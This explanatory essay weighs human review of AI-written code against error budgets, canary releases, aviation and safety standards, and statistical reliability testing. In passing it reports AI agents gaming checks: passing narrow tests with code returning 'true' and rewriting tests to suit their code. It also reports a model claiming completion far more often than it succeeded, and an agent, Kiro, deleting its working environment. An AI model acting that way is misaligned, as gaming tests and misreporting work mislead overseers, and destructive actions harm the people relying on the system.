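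StrongDM, a security company, forbids human review of code on one of its teams. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) describes how he and two colleagues set up this "software factory" in July 2025, where people don't write code either. Ordinary tests were a poor substitute for review, because an agent could pass a narrow test with code that just returned "true". The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user is trying to do from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase so that agents couldn't rewrite them to suit the code. It also built working copies of services such as Okta, Slack and Google Docs, on which it can run thousands of scenarios an hour.

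StrongDM measures success by "satisfaction", the fraction of these runs that would probably satisfy the user. This figure could be expressed in nines, but it depends on the AI model that judges the runs. If the judge lets half of the bad runs pass, the true failure rate is twice the measured one. McCarthy publishes no satisfaction scores, fault rates or outage figures. He does say that a team spending less than $1,000 a day on AI use per engineer has "room for improvement". Over 250 working days, that is $250,000 per engineer. Although this money pays for writing the code as well as checking it, automated checking on this scale clearly has a cost.

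Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a similar effort at OpenAI on a larger codebase. A team of three engineers, later seven, had the company's Codex agent write every line of an internal product. In five months they merged about 1,500 changes and produced roughly a million lines of code. Human review is optional. Codex reviews its own changes, then responds to feedback from other agents until they all approve. Automated rules enforce the structure of the code, and Codex can start the application, operate it through a browser and inspect its logs. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand.

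The OpenAI team accepts that some changes will go in with faults. Few checks can block a change, and when a test fails intermittently the team often reruns it later, since "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". By the availability formula, a service can break more often without losing availability if its owners repair it faster. That tradeoff is reasonable for an internal product with a few hundred users but bad for software whose failures nobody can undo. Lopopolo says the approach would be irresponsible for a team with low throughput. He gives no fault rate or availability figure, and he doesn't know how well the design of the code will hold up over several years. His team used to spend every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop", then gave that job to agents too.

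Both teams also started with no existing code. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, points out that most teams don't, and compares their agents to self-driving cars on roads full of human drivers. These agents have a harder job because they have to work in code that people wrote and are still changing.

### Where a person stayed in control

The healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied shows more clearly what people still do when they don't read the code. Its operator had no formal training in software engineering and couldn't have built it alone. Her agents wrote software for a healthcare practice's notes, scheduling and payroll. The researchers interviewed her in June and August 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

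She approved every change before it went live, but by using the software instead of reading the code. She approved the approach to each feature before an agent implemented it. The change then had to pass the project's tests and a review by a second agent that wasn't given the first one's conversation. After that she tried it herself on a private copy of the site. The agents had no access to live data, and she decided which lessons became standing instructions for later sessions. For difficult decisions she put the same question to models from several companies, without giving any of them the others' answers.

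That worked well for behaviour she could see, but the clearest failures were hidden from her. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so it left out any that had stopped. In the most damaging case, a monitor misclassified long-running work as failed and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

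If one of the hypothetical team's automated checks had been catching 80% of the faults that reached it and stopped running without anyone noticing, about five times as many faults would get past the automated checks. A report like the operator's could still show a 100% pass rate. The operator told the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes," and she sensibly recreated failures on purpose to confirm that the tests caught them.

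Ferris and Bonilla also compared her checks with three standard lists of security risks and the US health-privacy rules, none of which had informed the checks. She already had some check for 69 of the 84 items (82%), but this doesn't show what share of faults the checks would catch. The study covers one operator and one platform and doesn't establish that her workflow reduced faults. Her reviewing agents came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have shared its blind spots.

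### Knowledge and liability

In *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?*, a March 2026 post on the ploeh blog, the programmer Mark Seemann asked how you know code works if you neither write it nor look at it. He thought testing was the best answer anyone had, but that making AI systems responsible for the tests didn't solve the problem.

By October Seemann was calling this a "knee-jerk reaction from an old programmer". Programmers often misunderstand their own code. Some research ranks code review among the more effective ways of finding bugs, but reviewers still miss some, and people who write tests overlook cases. Reading code never established that it was correct, so it makes little sense to demand certainty from a process that leaves out the reading. As with self-driving cars, the new process only has to be better than the human one. Seemann sees no inherent barrier to that, though he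 doesn't claim it has happened yet.

That is a good reply to a demand for certainty, but a team that drops a fallible reviewer must still replace the reliability that reviewer provided. It can't rely on the agent's own report that the work is finished. In one set of trials that Jarmak describes, a model submitted work every time but solved only 44% of the tasks.

Knowing how the code works also matters after release, when somebody has to change it. Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, argues that nobody can own software without understanding it, and accepts unread code in only three cases: proofs of concept, personal software and cyberattacks. Bouchery (2026), in *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*, would reply that the understanding belongs in an up-to-date specification. Before any coding starts, his agent turns the specification into plain-language tests with as many edge cases as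 it can find. It later compiles these into a script that queries the application without using an AI model, so the script's verdict can't be a hallucination. The next agent can consult the specification instead of searching the code, where it might miss a dependency. Bouchery admits that the verdict is only as good as the test, and the tests wouldn't catch a mistake in the specification.

Seemann's objection about liability would remain even if AI-written code had fewer faults than human code, because it would still have some. Most faults can be corrected, such as a wrongly calculated discount, but a few cause harm that can't be undone. He cites the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients fatal overdoses, and imagines a judge telling the person who approved such a release, "I can't send an LLM to prison, but I *can* sentence you." His precedent is James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer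 who went to prison over the company's emissions scandal, but that case concerned deliberate cheating, so it is a weak precedent for honest mistakes.

The law may hold the company responsible first. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, commenting on a German ruling that made Google liable for errors in its AI-written search summaries, argued that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them (quoted in Willison 2026). Under that principle, a company would be responsible for its software whether or not anyone had read the code. But Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* warns that existing legal frameworks rest on the assumption that somebody looked at the work, which nobody at StrongDM did.

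Monperrus would keep a named person for code that requires legal accountability. That person's signature doesn't make the code more reliable unless they also read the change or check it in some other way. Seemann expects people to "play the odds", and he points to Denmark, where the traffic authority approved Tesla's self-driving system in June 2026 on condition that the driver remains responsible for the car.

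## The case for matching review to the cost of failure

Karpathy exempts vibe coding from his warning about nines, and Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes. Both accept that some software needs more checking than other software. Many engineers base their whole position on this. They think no single number of nines suits all software, so the amount of human review should vary too, and a team should set it by working out how much damage a failure would do.

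Engineers worked this way long before AI wrote code. Teams that run large online services give each service an allowance for failure, which its developers may use up. Engineers who certify aircraft and industrial machinery classify software by the worst harm it could do and require more checks for the more dangerous classes.

### Why Google doesn't aim for 100%

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is Google's name for the work of keeping its services running. In *Tenets of SRE*, Treynor Sloss (2017) calls 100% "the wrong reliability target for basically everything", apart from devices such as pacemakers. Google measured typical error rates of 0.01% to 1% for internet providers, and users give a service little credit for failing less often than their own connections.

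The other reason is that cost rises steeply. Google has found that one improvement in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before it, a far steeper increase than in Karpathy's account, where every nine takes the same amount of work. The cost includes both spare machines and the time of engineers who could have been building something users would notice. Google therefore treats a target as a maximum as well as a minimum, because a team whose service comfortably beats its target has probably been too cautious.

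Treynor Sloss regards choosing a target as a business decision, not a technical one. The right target depends on what users will tolerate, what else they could use, and whether they would use the service less if it failed more. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it set a lower target for the site than for its business office software, because YouTube was changing fast and new features mattered more.

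When failures directly reduce sales, Google can calculate what an extra nine of availability is worth. If a service has $1 million of revenue and every request is worth the same, going from three nines to four (99.9% to 99.99%) raises availability by 0.09 percentage points and is worth $900, so the company shouldn't spend more than that on it. A service with $1 billion of revenue would gain $900,000. Paying people to read every change could therefore be worthwhile for the large service but not the small one, even if they ran identical code. The calculation leaves out damage to users' trust and the company's reputation, which Google admits is very hard to measure.

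### How a team spends an error budget

An error budget is one minus the availability target. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a game with a 99.9% target. If the game receives a million requests in four weeks, its budget is 1,000 failures. A monitoring system counts the failures, so neither the developers nor the reliability engineers can adjust the total. For a service with a 99.999% target, an incident that fails 0.0002% of a quarter's requests uses a fifth of that quarter's budget.

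While some budget remains, developers may release what they like. Once it runs out, Thurgood's policy stops every change except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent problems, until the service is back within its target for the preceding four weeks. During that time, developers must work on reliability if their own bug or procedural mistake used up the budget, but may keep building features if the cause was a company-wide network failure. Any incident that uses more than 20% of the four-week budget requires a written investigation and at least one top-priority repair.

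Treynor Sloss attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system, which supports stopping changes even though it is a crude remedy. Roth (2015), a Google engineer who called the allowance an "unreliability budget", also traced most outages to releasing changes.

The consequences of exceeding an error budget depend partly on the accounting period. Google Cloud (2018) points out that if budgets reset each calendar month, a team that exceeds its budget on the first day cannot release for the rest of the month, while a team that does so on the 28th may lose nothing because its next release was due the following month anyway. A rolling window avoids this. Teams can also slow releases as the budget runs low instead of waiting for it to reach zero.

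An error budget lets a team test how much human review it needs. If the team has budget left over every month, it can drop some reviews and see whether failures increase. If the budget is nearly gone, the developers have their own reason to want more review, since another outage would stop their launches. This only works for failures that the monitoring system counts.

### From a service target to an escape rate

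Error budgets limit downtime or failed requests, but code review affects the share of changes that ship with a fault. To convert one into the other, a team needs to know how much downtime a typical faulty change causes:

permitted escape rate = permitted downtime / (number of changes × length of outage × share of users affected)

Suppose the team that ships 1,000 changes a month has a four-nines availability target. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so the target allows 4.32 minutes of downtime. If each faulty change takes the whole service down for 20 minutes, the team can release only about one faulty change every four and a half months, an escape rate of about 0.02%.

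The team could instead release each change to 1% of users first, watch for errors, and roll back (return to the previous version) if anything goes wrong. Engineers call this a canary release. A faulty change then causes the equivalent of 0.2 minutes of full downtime, and the permitted escape rate rises to about 2%. The third row of the table covers the case where the trial reveals only 90% of faults and the rest cause a full 20-minute outage.

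| How the team releases changes | Downtime per faulty change | Faulty changes allowed per month | Permitted escape rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To everyone at once | 20 minutes | 0.2 | 0.02% | 3.7 |
| To 1% of users first, and the trial reveals every fault | 0.2 minutes | 22 | 2% | 1.7 |
| To 1% of users first, and the trial reveals 90% of faults | 2.2 minutes | 2 | 0.2% | 2.7 |

After automated checks, the team has an escape rate of 0.5%. If it releases to everyone at once, a human reviewer would have to catch 96% of the remaining faults. If it instead releases to 1% of users first and always notices the problem there, it needs no reviewer, because its five faulty changes a month use only one minute of the budget. Fast rollback and limited exposure can therefore replace as many as two nines of checking.

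Treynor and colleagues list three ways to improve availability: have fewer outages, make each one affect fewer users, or recover faster. Code review helps only with the first.

However, a canary release, like any other check, can miss faults. If it caught 90% of them, the team would need to bring back its reviewer to catch about 60% of the remaining faults. To work without a reviewer, the team would need a canary release that catches about 97% of faults.

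Background errors and a rise in the number of changes would both shrink the allowance for faulty changes. In Google Cloud's practice scenarios for engineers, background errors use half the budget before anyone releases anything, which would halve every escape rate in the table. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes Google's preparations for AI to quadruple the number of changes. If everything else stays the same, that would cut the permitted escape rate to a quarter. With a perfect canary, the limit would fall to 0.54%, which a team at 0.5% would only just meet.

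### What a canary release can miss

Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a release that breaks 20% of requests. If the new version, called the canary, receives 5% of traffic, the overall error rate is only 1%. Limiting its traffic protects users but makes the fault harder to see in the overall rate, so engineers have to compare the canary's error rate with the old version's.

Google Cloud warns that faults that break only a few requests are even harder to notice. Suppose a service handles 2.5 million requests a day and a new fault breaks one in 10,000. In a 20-minute trial on 1% of traffic, the new version would receive about 350 requests and have about a 3% chance of showing even one failure. If the fault stayed in place, it would use up a four-nines budget by itself. A longer or larger trial would help, but some performance problems appear only under heavy load, which a small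 trial may never produce.

Time also limits how many changes a team can canary. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries make it hard to tell which change caused an error. A team that makes 1,000 changes a month and runs canaries day and night has 43 minutes for each. It can bundle several changes into one release, but then it has to roll back the whole bundle if one change is bad.

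Rollback also gets riskier as changes come faster. If dozens of changes have gone in since the last good version, returning to it may remove a security fix along with the fault. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the intervening pull request problem. A team shipping 33 changes a day faces it even when a fault takes only a day to notice. They recommend feature flags, which can turn off one piece of code while the rest keeps running, and having AI write a quick repair instead of rolling back.

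### Failures that nobody can roll back

Rolling back restores the old program but doesn't undo what the faulty one did. *Canarying Releases* notes in a footnote that its analysis doesn't cover incidents such as a data leak.

Google compares two faults in an application that stores people's contacts. One sometimes stops profile pictures from loading. The other shows a user's private contacts to somebody else, and Google would take the whole service down to fix it. The error budget is nearly useless for telling these faults apart, because the missing pictures count as failed requests, while a request that returns the wrong person's contacts may be recorded as a success and use none of the budget.

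Releasing to 1% of users limits how many people a leak affects. With ten million users, though, a leak at that stage can still expose the contacts of 100,000 people, and a fast rollback won't make those contacts private again. Leaks of passwords and other secrets are slightly easier to recover from, since the owners can replace them if they find out in time. Backups can restore deleted data if somebody has checked that they work, but nothing can reverse a fatal overdose from a radiotherapy machine.

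For changes that could do this kind of damage, the required reliability has to come from checks before release. People who want to match review to how much harm a failure could do would therefore have reviewers spend their time on code that deletes records, handles passwords or controls a machine, and leave most of the rest to automated checks and canary releases.

Google already applies a rule like this to AI agents that repair its live systems. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, its AI Operator fixes minor incidents by itself but needs an engineer's approval for critical operations. A separate control system can also send a repair the agent would normally make itself to a person if the risk looks unusually high at that moment. For new code, Papapanagiotou and colleagues want engineers to review designs and intentions before an AI writes anything, because they expect line-by-line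 review of four to ten times as much code to become rubber-stamping. They present this approach as the direction Google should take and give no fault rates for it.

### Safety integrity levels

Safety engineers can't adjust their checking according to how many explosions occur, so they decide in advance how much to do. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels, each ten times as strict as the one below. Standards for process plants, railways and cars derive from it.

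| Level | Rarely needed functions: chance of failing when needed | Functions in constant use: chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

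The right-hand column looks much stricter mostly because it uses different units. A year has 8,760 hours, so a function that fails once in ten million hours has a little under a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year. A level 3 emergency system needed once a year has about the same chance of failing in that year.

Engineers choose a level by starting from how often the harm would be tolerable. Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously once every ten years, and the owner will tolerate one explosion in 50,000 years. The automatic shutdown may then fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, which puts it in level 3. If the pressure rose dangerously only once a century, one failure in 500 would be acceptable and level 2 would be enough. The formula for escape rates uses the same kind of division, with minutes of downtime in place of explosions.

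Engineers can estimate failure rates for valves and sensors from experience with similar parts. For software, the standard relies mainly on prescribed techniques. At higher levels, it recommends more techniques and recommends them more strongly. It also requires the safety assessor to be more independent. At level 1 the assessor can be another person in the same company, while at level 4 it must be a separate organisation.

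### How aviation decides the amount of checking

The best-known reliability target comes from aviation, where a failure that could destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or 114,000 years of continuous flying. Regulators derived this from accident history. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their technical systems caused about a tenth of those, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner had about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, an admittedly arbitrary guess, and divided the risk among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion hours. The target therefore applies to each type of catastrophic failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. It is disputed whether anyone can show that software meets such a rate.

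DO-178C is the standard for software on aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts it as one way, though not the only way, to show that software complies with its regulations. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), a safety assessment first establishes how serious a failure of each function would be. The answer determines the software's level, and the developer should then meet every objective for that level. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools to the industry, gives these figures:

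| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Permitted rate per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | May exceed 1 in 100,000 | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | No limit | 0 | 0 |

An objective is something the developer must show with evidence, for example that the code meets its detailed requirements. If an objective is "with independence", someone who didn't produce the item must verify it, according to Ansys. Other published counts of objectives with independence are three lower at each level, but they rise by the same amounts from level D to level A.

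From level C to level A, the permitted failure rate falls by a factor of 10,000, or four nines. The number of objectives rises by only nine, while the number that require independence roughly quadruples. Aviation responds to greater danger mostly by having someone other than its author check the work, and much less by adding checks. Testing also becomes more thorough. At level C, tests must run every statement in the program, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

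No other rule connects a target to an amount of checking so explicitly, but the connection is a matter of judgement. Committees of experts chose the objectives, and nobody calculated that meeting 71 of them would result in a rate of one failure in a billion hours. The standard itself says that developing software to a given level doesn't assign it a failure rate.

### AI-written code in aircraft

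Neither European nor American aviation regulators seem to have a special rule for AI-written code yet, so companies have to work from the existing rules on software tools. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) summarises these rules. Compilers and code generators can introduce errors, so developers who want to rely on such a tool without fully checking its output by hand must first qualify it under the DO-330 standard by producing evidence that it works reliably for its intended purpose.

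EASA (2026) took the same approach to AI in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities. It wrote that AI tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. If a company relies on the output in safety-related work without that verification, EASA wrote, it should qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk. EASA discussed AI tools in general and didn't mention code, but a coding agent appears to fit the description.

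Qualifying a large language model in this way isn't currently feasible, so a company that uses one to write level A software must verify everything the model writes against all 71 objectives, with the usual independence. The model may save time on writing the code, but it saves little on checking it. Using a second AI as the checker doesn't obviously help, because the company would then be relying on that AI's output and would need to qualify it too.

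This doesn't quite require a person to read every change, since developers may use qualified tools for some of the verification. EASA also warns that putting a human in the loop isn't enough by itself, and asks whether the person's expected role is realistic.

Independence between author and checker is harder to interpret when the author is a machine. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that standards such as DO-178C were not written for a non-human author whose checker may fail in the same ways as the author.

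The American position is less clear. The consultancy JDA Solutions reports in *BWB and AI* (2026) that no Federal Aviation Administration rule or advisory circular covers AI-based aircraft design. JDA expects the agency to hold AI output to the same safety requirements as any other design data.

More specific guidance is coming. In June, ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, listed two relevant standards: a draft of ISO 22440 with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, and ED-324, an aviation standard due at the end of the year. EASA (2026) opened its latest concept paper for comment until August. The paper mainly extends EASA's guidance on AI that helps to operate aircraft, including cases where no person is present.

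### Overruled budgets and misjudged risks

The obvious objection to error budgets is that managers will ignore them when a launch matters enough. Google concedes that the budgets depend on reliability engineers having the authority to stop a launch. It also lets a team loosen its target if the team is struggling to release features. That is sensible if users don't mind the extra failures, but a team with a deadline will easily believe they don't. Under Thurgood's policy, disputes over the budget go to the chief technology officer, who presumably also wants the product to launch.

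Defenders reply that a company should decide how it will respond before a dispute starts. Google Cloud recommends that the business agree in advance to prioritise any repairs an investigation calls for after a service exceeds its error budget. This advice comes from the company that invented the system, and it doesn't show how often teams follow it. But teams can also ignore mandatory review. Amazon's most expensive outage of March 2026 followed a change that somebody had released without the required approval.

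Misjudging the consequences in advance is a more serious problem. The AWS engineers who let Kiro work on a cost calculator probably didn't think the task was dangerous, but Kiro deleted the environment it was working in. Some failures don't come from any single change. Google's handbook, *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026), has a chapter on major outages in which no component failed, and describes how the company is adopting methods from safety engineering to anticipate them. A team would miss these outages if it rated changes one at a time or had a person read them that way.

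An error budget corrects some misjudgements automatically. If a supposedly harmless kind of change keeps causing outages, the team will run out of budget and have to investigate. This doesn't help when the first failure is irreversible. For those cases, a team can classify changes by what the code can reach instead of what its author expects it to do. A change that can access customers' records is then high-risk, even if it looks trivial.

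Whether selective review is as safe as reviewing everything depends partly on how many dangerous changes the team still misclassifies. Suppose 20 of the team's 1,000 monthly changes could do irreversible harm, and each, like the other changes, has a 0.5% chance of containing a fault after the automated checks. If a reviewer reads everything and catches 80% of faults, a dangerous one ships about once in 50 months. If the team fails to flag two of the 20 and the reviewer reads only the other 18, a dangerous fault ships about once in 36 months, but the reviewer has 982 fewer changes to read. If the extra time lets the reviewer catch 90% of faults instead of 80%, the interval rises to about 53 months, slightly better than with review of everything. But if the team fails to flag ten of the 20, a dangerous fault ships about once in 18 months even with the more careful reviewer.

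## The case that the highest targets cannot be demonstrated by testing or review

Some reliability researchers argue that nobody can show, before an aircraft enters service, that its software meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, because testing would take far too long and reading the code doesn't produce a failure rate. If they are right, nobody can justify mandatory review as a way to prove that software meets the target, although review may still remove faults. A team can use the same calculation to work out how long it must wait before it can trust a coding agent's record.

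### How many clean trials a target requires

If a program fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p has to keep going until a program that fails with probability p would have had only a 5% chance of getting that far:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

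Taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln(0.05) is very close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a failure probability of one in 1,000, the exact number is 2,995, according to the documentation of the Python library reliability. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence | Time for 95% at 1,000 trials a month |
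|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 9 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 3 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 2.5 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 250 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 250,000 years |

O'Reilly's *Case Summary* points out that the rule requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure. For software, the trials must also resemble real use, and every wrong answer must be detected.

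A busy online service collects trials quickly. At 2.5 million requests a day, it handles 30,000 in 17 minutes, so it can demonstrate four nines per request soon after a release. However, those requests are more alike than the rule assumes, and they rarely include unusual cases such as a request made on 29 February. Testing and live traffic can still provide decent evidence for the targets that most companies set. The researchers' argument applies to much higher targets and to systems that produce trials slowly, such as coding agents.

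### A coding agent's record

For a coding agent, each change is a trial. To show an escape rate below 0.1%, the hypothetical team would need to ship about 3,000 changes in a row without a fault, which would take three months.

An agent that only just meets the target would nearly always fail this test, since it has a 5% chance of producing 3,000 clean changes. To have an even chance of passing, it would need a true escape rate of about 0.023%, less than a quarter of the target. The team can allow for a fault or two by running a longer test. One fault in about 4,700 changes, or two in about 6,300, supports the same claim.

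The record also misses any faults the team doesn't notice. Many of the faults Adams studied at IBM would stay dormant for thousands of years, so a change that has caused no trouble in three months may well be faulty. A record of 3,000 changes without noticeable trouble shows only that fewer than one in 1,000 causes such trouble soon after release. That may be all a team needs to know if it manages its service with an error budget.

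Developers replace coding models every few months, so it matters whether evidence from the old version still counts. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) write in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that reliability evidence expires when the model, its tools or the documents it draws on change, and that engineers should then retest whatever the change affects. Under this rule, the team could never show four nines, because it would have to use the same model for two and a half years.

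A similar question came up over the shutdown software of a nuclear reactor. The operator volunteered to run about 5,000 simulated emergencies to show a failure probability below one in 1,000. If the software failed one of them, engineers would have to repair it, and somebody would have to decide how long the next test should be. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, showed that repeating the same test can be too lenient, because an early failure suggests that the software is worse than expected. Their original test required 4,602 runs without a failure. They would require another 5,635 after a failure on the 1,000th run, but only 2,033 after a failure on the last run, because most of the earlier evidence still counts.

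Littlewood and Wright could give credit for earlier runs because they assumed that a repair removes one fault and adds none. A new model replaces the author of the code, so much less of the old evidence applies. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a formula that suggests how much. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is

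(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If five successive models had each met the team's target, the sixth would meet it with probability 6/7, or about 86%. That is a good reason for optimism, but it is well below 95% confidence. The figure also holds only if the sixth model resembles the other five. Littlewood and Strigini say that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software or the processes that produce it, so a careful team would restart the count with the sixth model.

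### Ten billion hours on test

Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. If the failure rate is constant, such a system runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails. One copy on a test bench would take about 1.1 million years to produce its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies, which would take 114,000 years. A single failure also gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. By the 3/p rule, 95% confidence that the system meets the target would require 30 billion hours of testing without a failure.

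Engineers had hoped to avoid this wait with reliability growth models, which track how the failure rate falls as a team finds and repairs faults, then extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried one on the data from Nagel and Skrivan's experiment, in which each repair removed one fault. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the failure probability:

ln(failure probability per input from the nth fault) = 0.2358 − 1.415n

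Each fault therefore causes a failure about a quarter as often as the one before, and takes four times as long to find. At ten inputs a second, a ten-hour flight has 360,000 inputs, so the probability of failure on each input must be no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the line is extended to this level, engineers would reach it by removing 23 faults, but the 23rd would cause a failure only once in 107 trillion inputs and take about 340,000 years to find. Across the six programs in the experiment, the estimated time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the line stays straight far beyond the data.

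Littlewood and Strigini saw a milder form of the same pattern in a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive an input but can be tested quickly. If each test takes R seconds, the system receives K inputs an hour, and it may fail with probability P in a mission of t hours, the expected time on test is

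R × K × t / P

If each test takes a tenth of a second and the target is the same one in a billion, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.1 million years of testing. One that receives an input every hour needs 32 years, one a day needs 16 months, and one a month needs 16 days. Reactor shutdown software is close to the systems that rarely receive inputs. Flight control software isn't, and its input rate can't be reduced to make testing easier. Butler and Finelli added that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that somebody has to check the answers. By this calculation, a payroll program that runs once a month would need only 16 days of testing, but its testers would need to know the right answer to nearly 14 million test payrolls.

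### What a clean record supports

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. Suppose an observer who knows nothing about a program has watched it run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running that long again without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has a 99% chance of getting through a ten-hour flight, which is two nines. Nine nines would take ten billion failure-free hours, the same figure that Butler and Finelli found.

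An observer can claim more reliability than the tests alone support only by starting with more confidence in the program. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but will test for only 1,000 hours, must essentially have believed in that reliability before the test began. A developer's good track record, a well-regarded method, or a design that combines separately written versions of the program could justify some of this belief. But Littlewood and Strigini found that even all of this evidence together would raise confidence only modestly.

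The argument doesn't rule out extremely reliable software. American telephone switches reportedly had no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence for that came from many switches in service, so nobody had it when the first one was installed. Aircraft regulators have had to make certification decisions without this kind of evidence. An official at the British Civil Aviation Authority, quoted in *Design for Validation*, admitted that the authority couldn't fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

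The most practical remedy in the 1993 paper is to design the surrounding system so that no program has to be that reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed greater reliability had to get it from a separate safety mechanism. For a company shipping AI-written code, a simple device that cuts the power may improve safety more than another reviewer would, because the device needs only a few nines of reliability, which people can verify by testing.

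Others later turned the argument into a fixed rule that nobody can demonstrate better than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objected that they had never set such a limit. The reliability an engineer can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence its owner can afford to collect. Much cheaper computing had also made it possible to simulate far more running time. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a million simulated copies would accumulate ten billion hours in about 14 months.

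But a simulation may not match reality, and the test oracle may misjudge the program's output. Littlewood and Strigini expected these doubts to matter more as computing got cheaper. If there is a 1% chance that a program has a dangerous fault whose effects the oracle can't recognise, that 1% chance remains however many tests the program passes.

The oracle can also take up most of the computing time. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes tests of a control algorithm already in use. One processor core could run the algorithm about a million times a second, but only 320 times a second when it also had to check the answers. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no settings has 134 million possible inputs. At 320 tests a second per core, 32 cores could try them all in under four hours, and the result would need no statistics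 because every input had been tested. With the 32-bit numbers common in ordinary software, the same test would take far longer than the age of the universe.

### Why reading code gives no failure rate

A reviewer who finds nothing wrong with a program has learned something about it, but still can't tell how often it will fail. Even an exact count of the remaining faults wouldn't give the failure rate, since some faults cause failures thousands of times as often as others.

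Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, argue that careful reading supports the claim that a program has no faults, rather than a claim about its failure rate. In their experience, the people who approve life-critical software already think this way. They see an extra check as improving the chance that the program is free of dangerous faults, and don't try to work out its effect on the failure rate.

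The two claims lead to very different predictions over a long period. If a program has no faults with probability P, and otherwise fails with probability q each time it is used, its chance of getting through T uses without a failure is

P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)ᵀ

The second term shrinks towards zero as T grows, but the first doesn't change. Bertolino and Strigini give the example of a critical system in a car model that sells a million units, each making 300 trips a year for ten years. If engineers know only that the system fails once in a billion trips, the chance of no failure in the three billion trips is 5%. If they are instead 90% sure that it contains no dangerous fault, the chance is at least 90%. By contrast, a reactor shutdown system that will be needed 60 times in 30 years has a 94% chance of never failing if its failure probability is one in 1,000, and testing can demonstrate a probability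 that low.

This is probably the best defence of human review for very high targets, because a moderately convincing reading of the code could be worth more than any feasible amount of testing. But the 90% is hard to justify. Bertolino and Strigini thought such a figure plausible only for extremely simple programs, or for a narrow claim such as the absence of one kind of failure. They wanted statistics on how many similar programs had turned out to be fault-free, but nobody was collecting them. The 3/p rule applies to these statistics too, so a company would need about 30 fault-free programs in a row to show that its review process delivers them at least 90% of the time.

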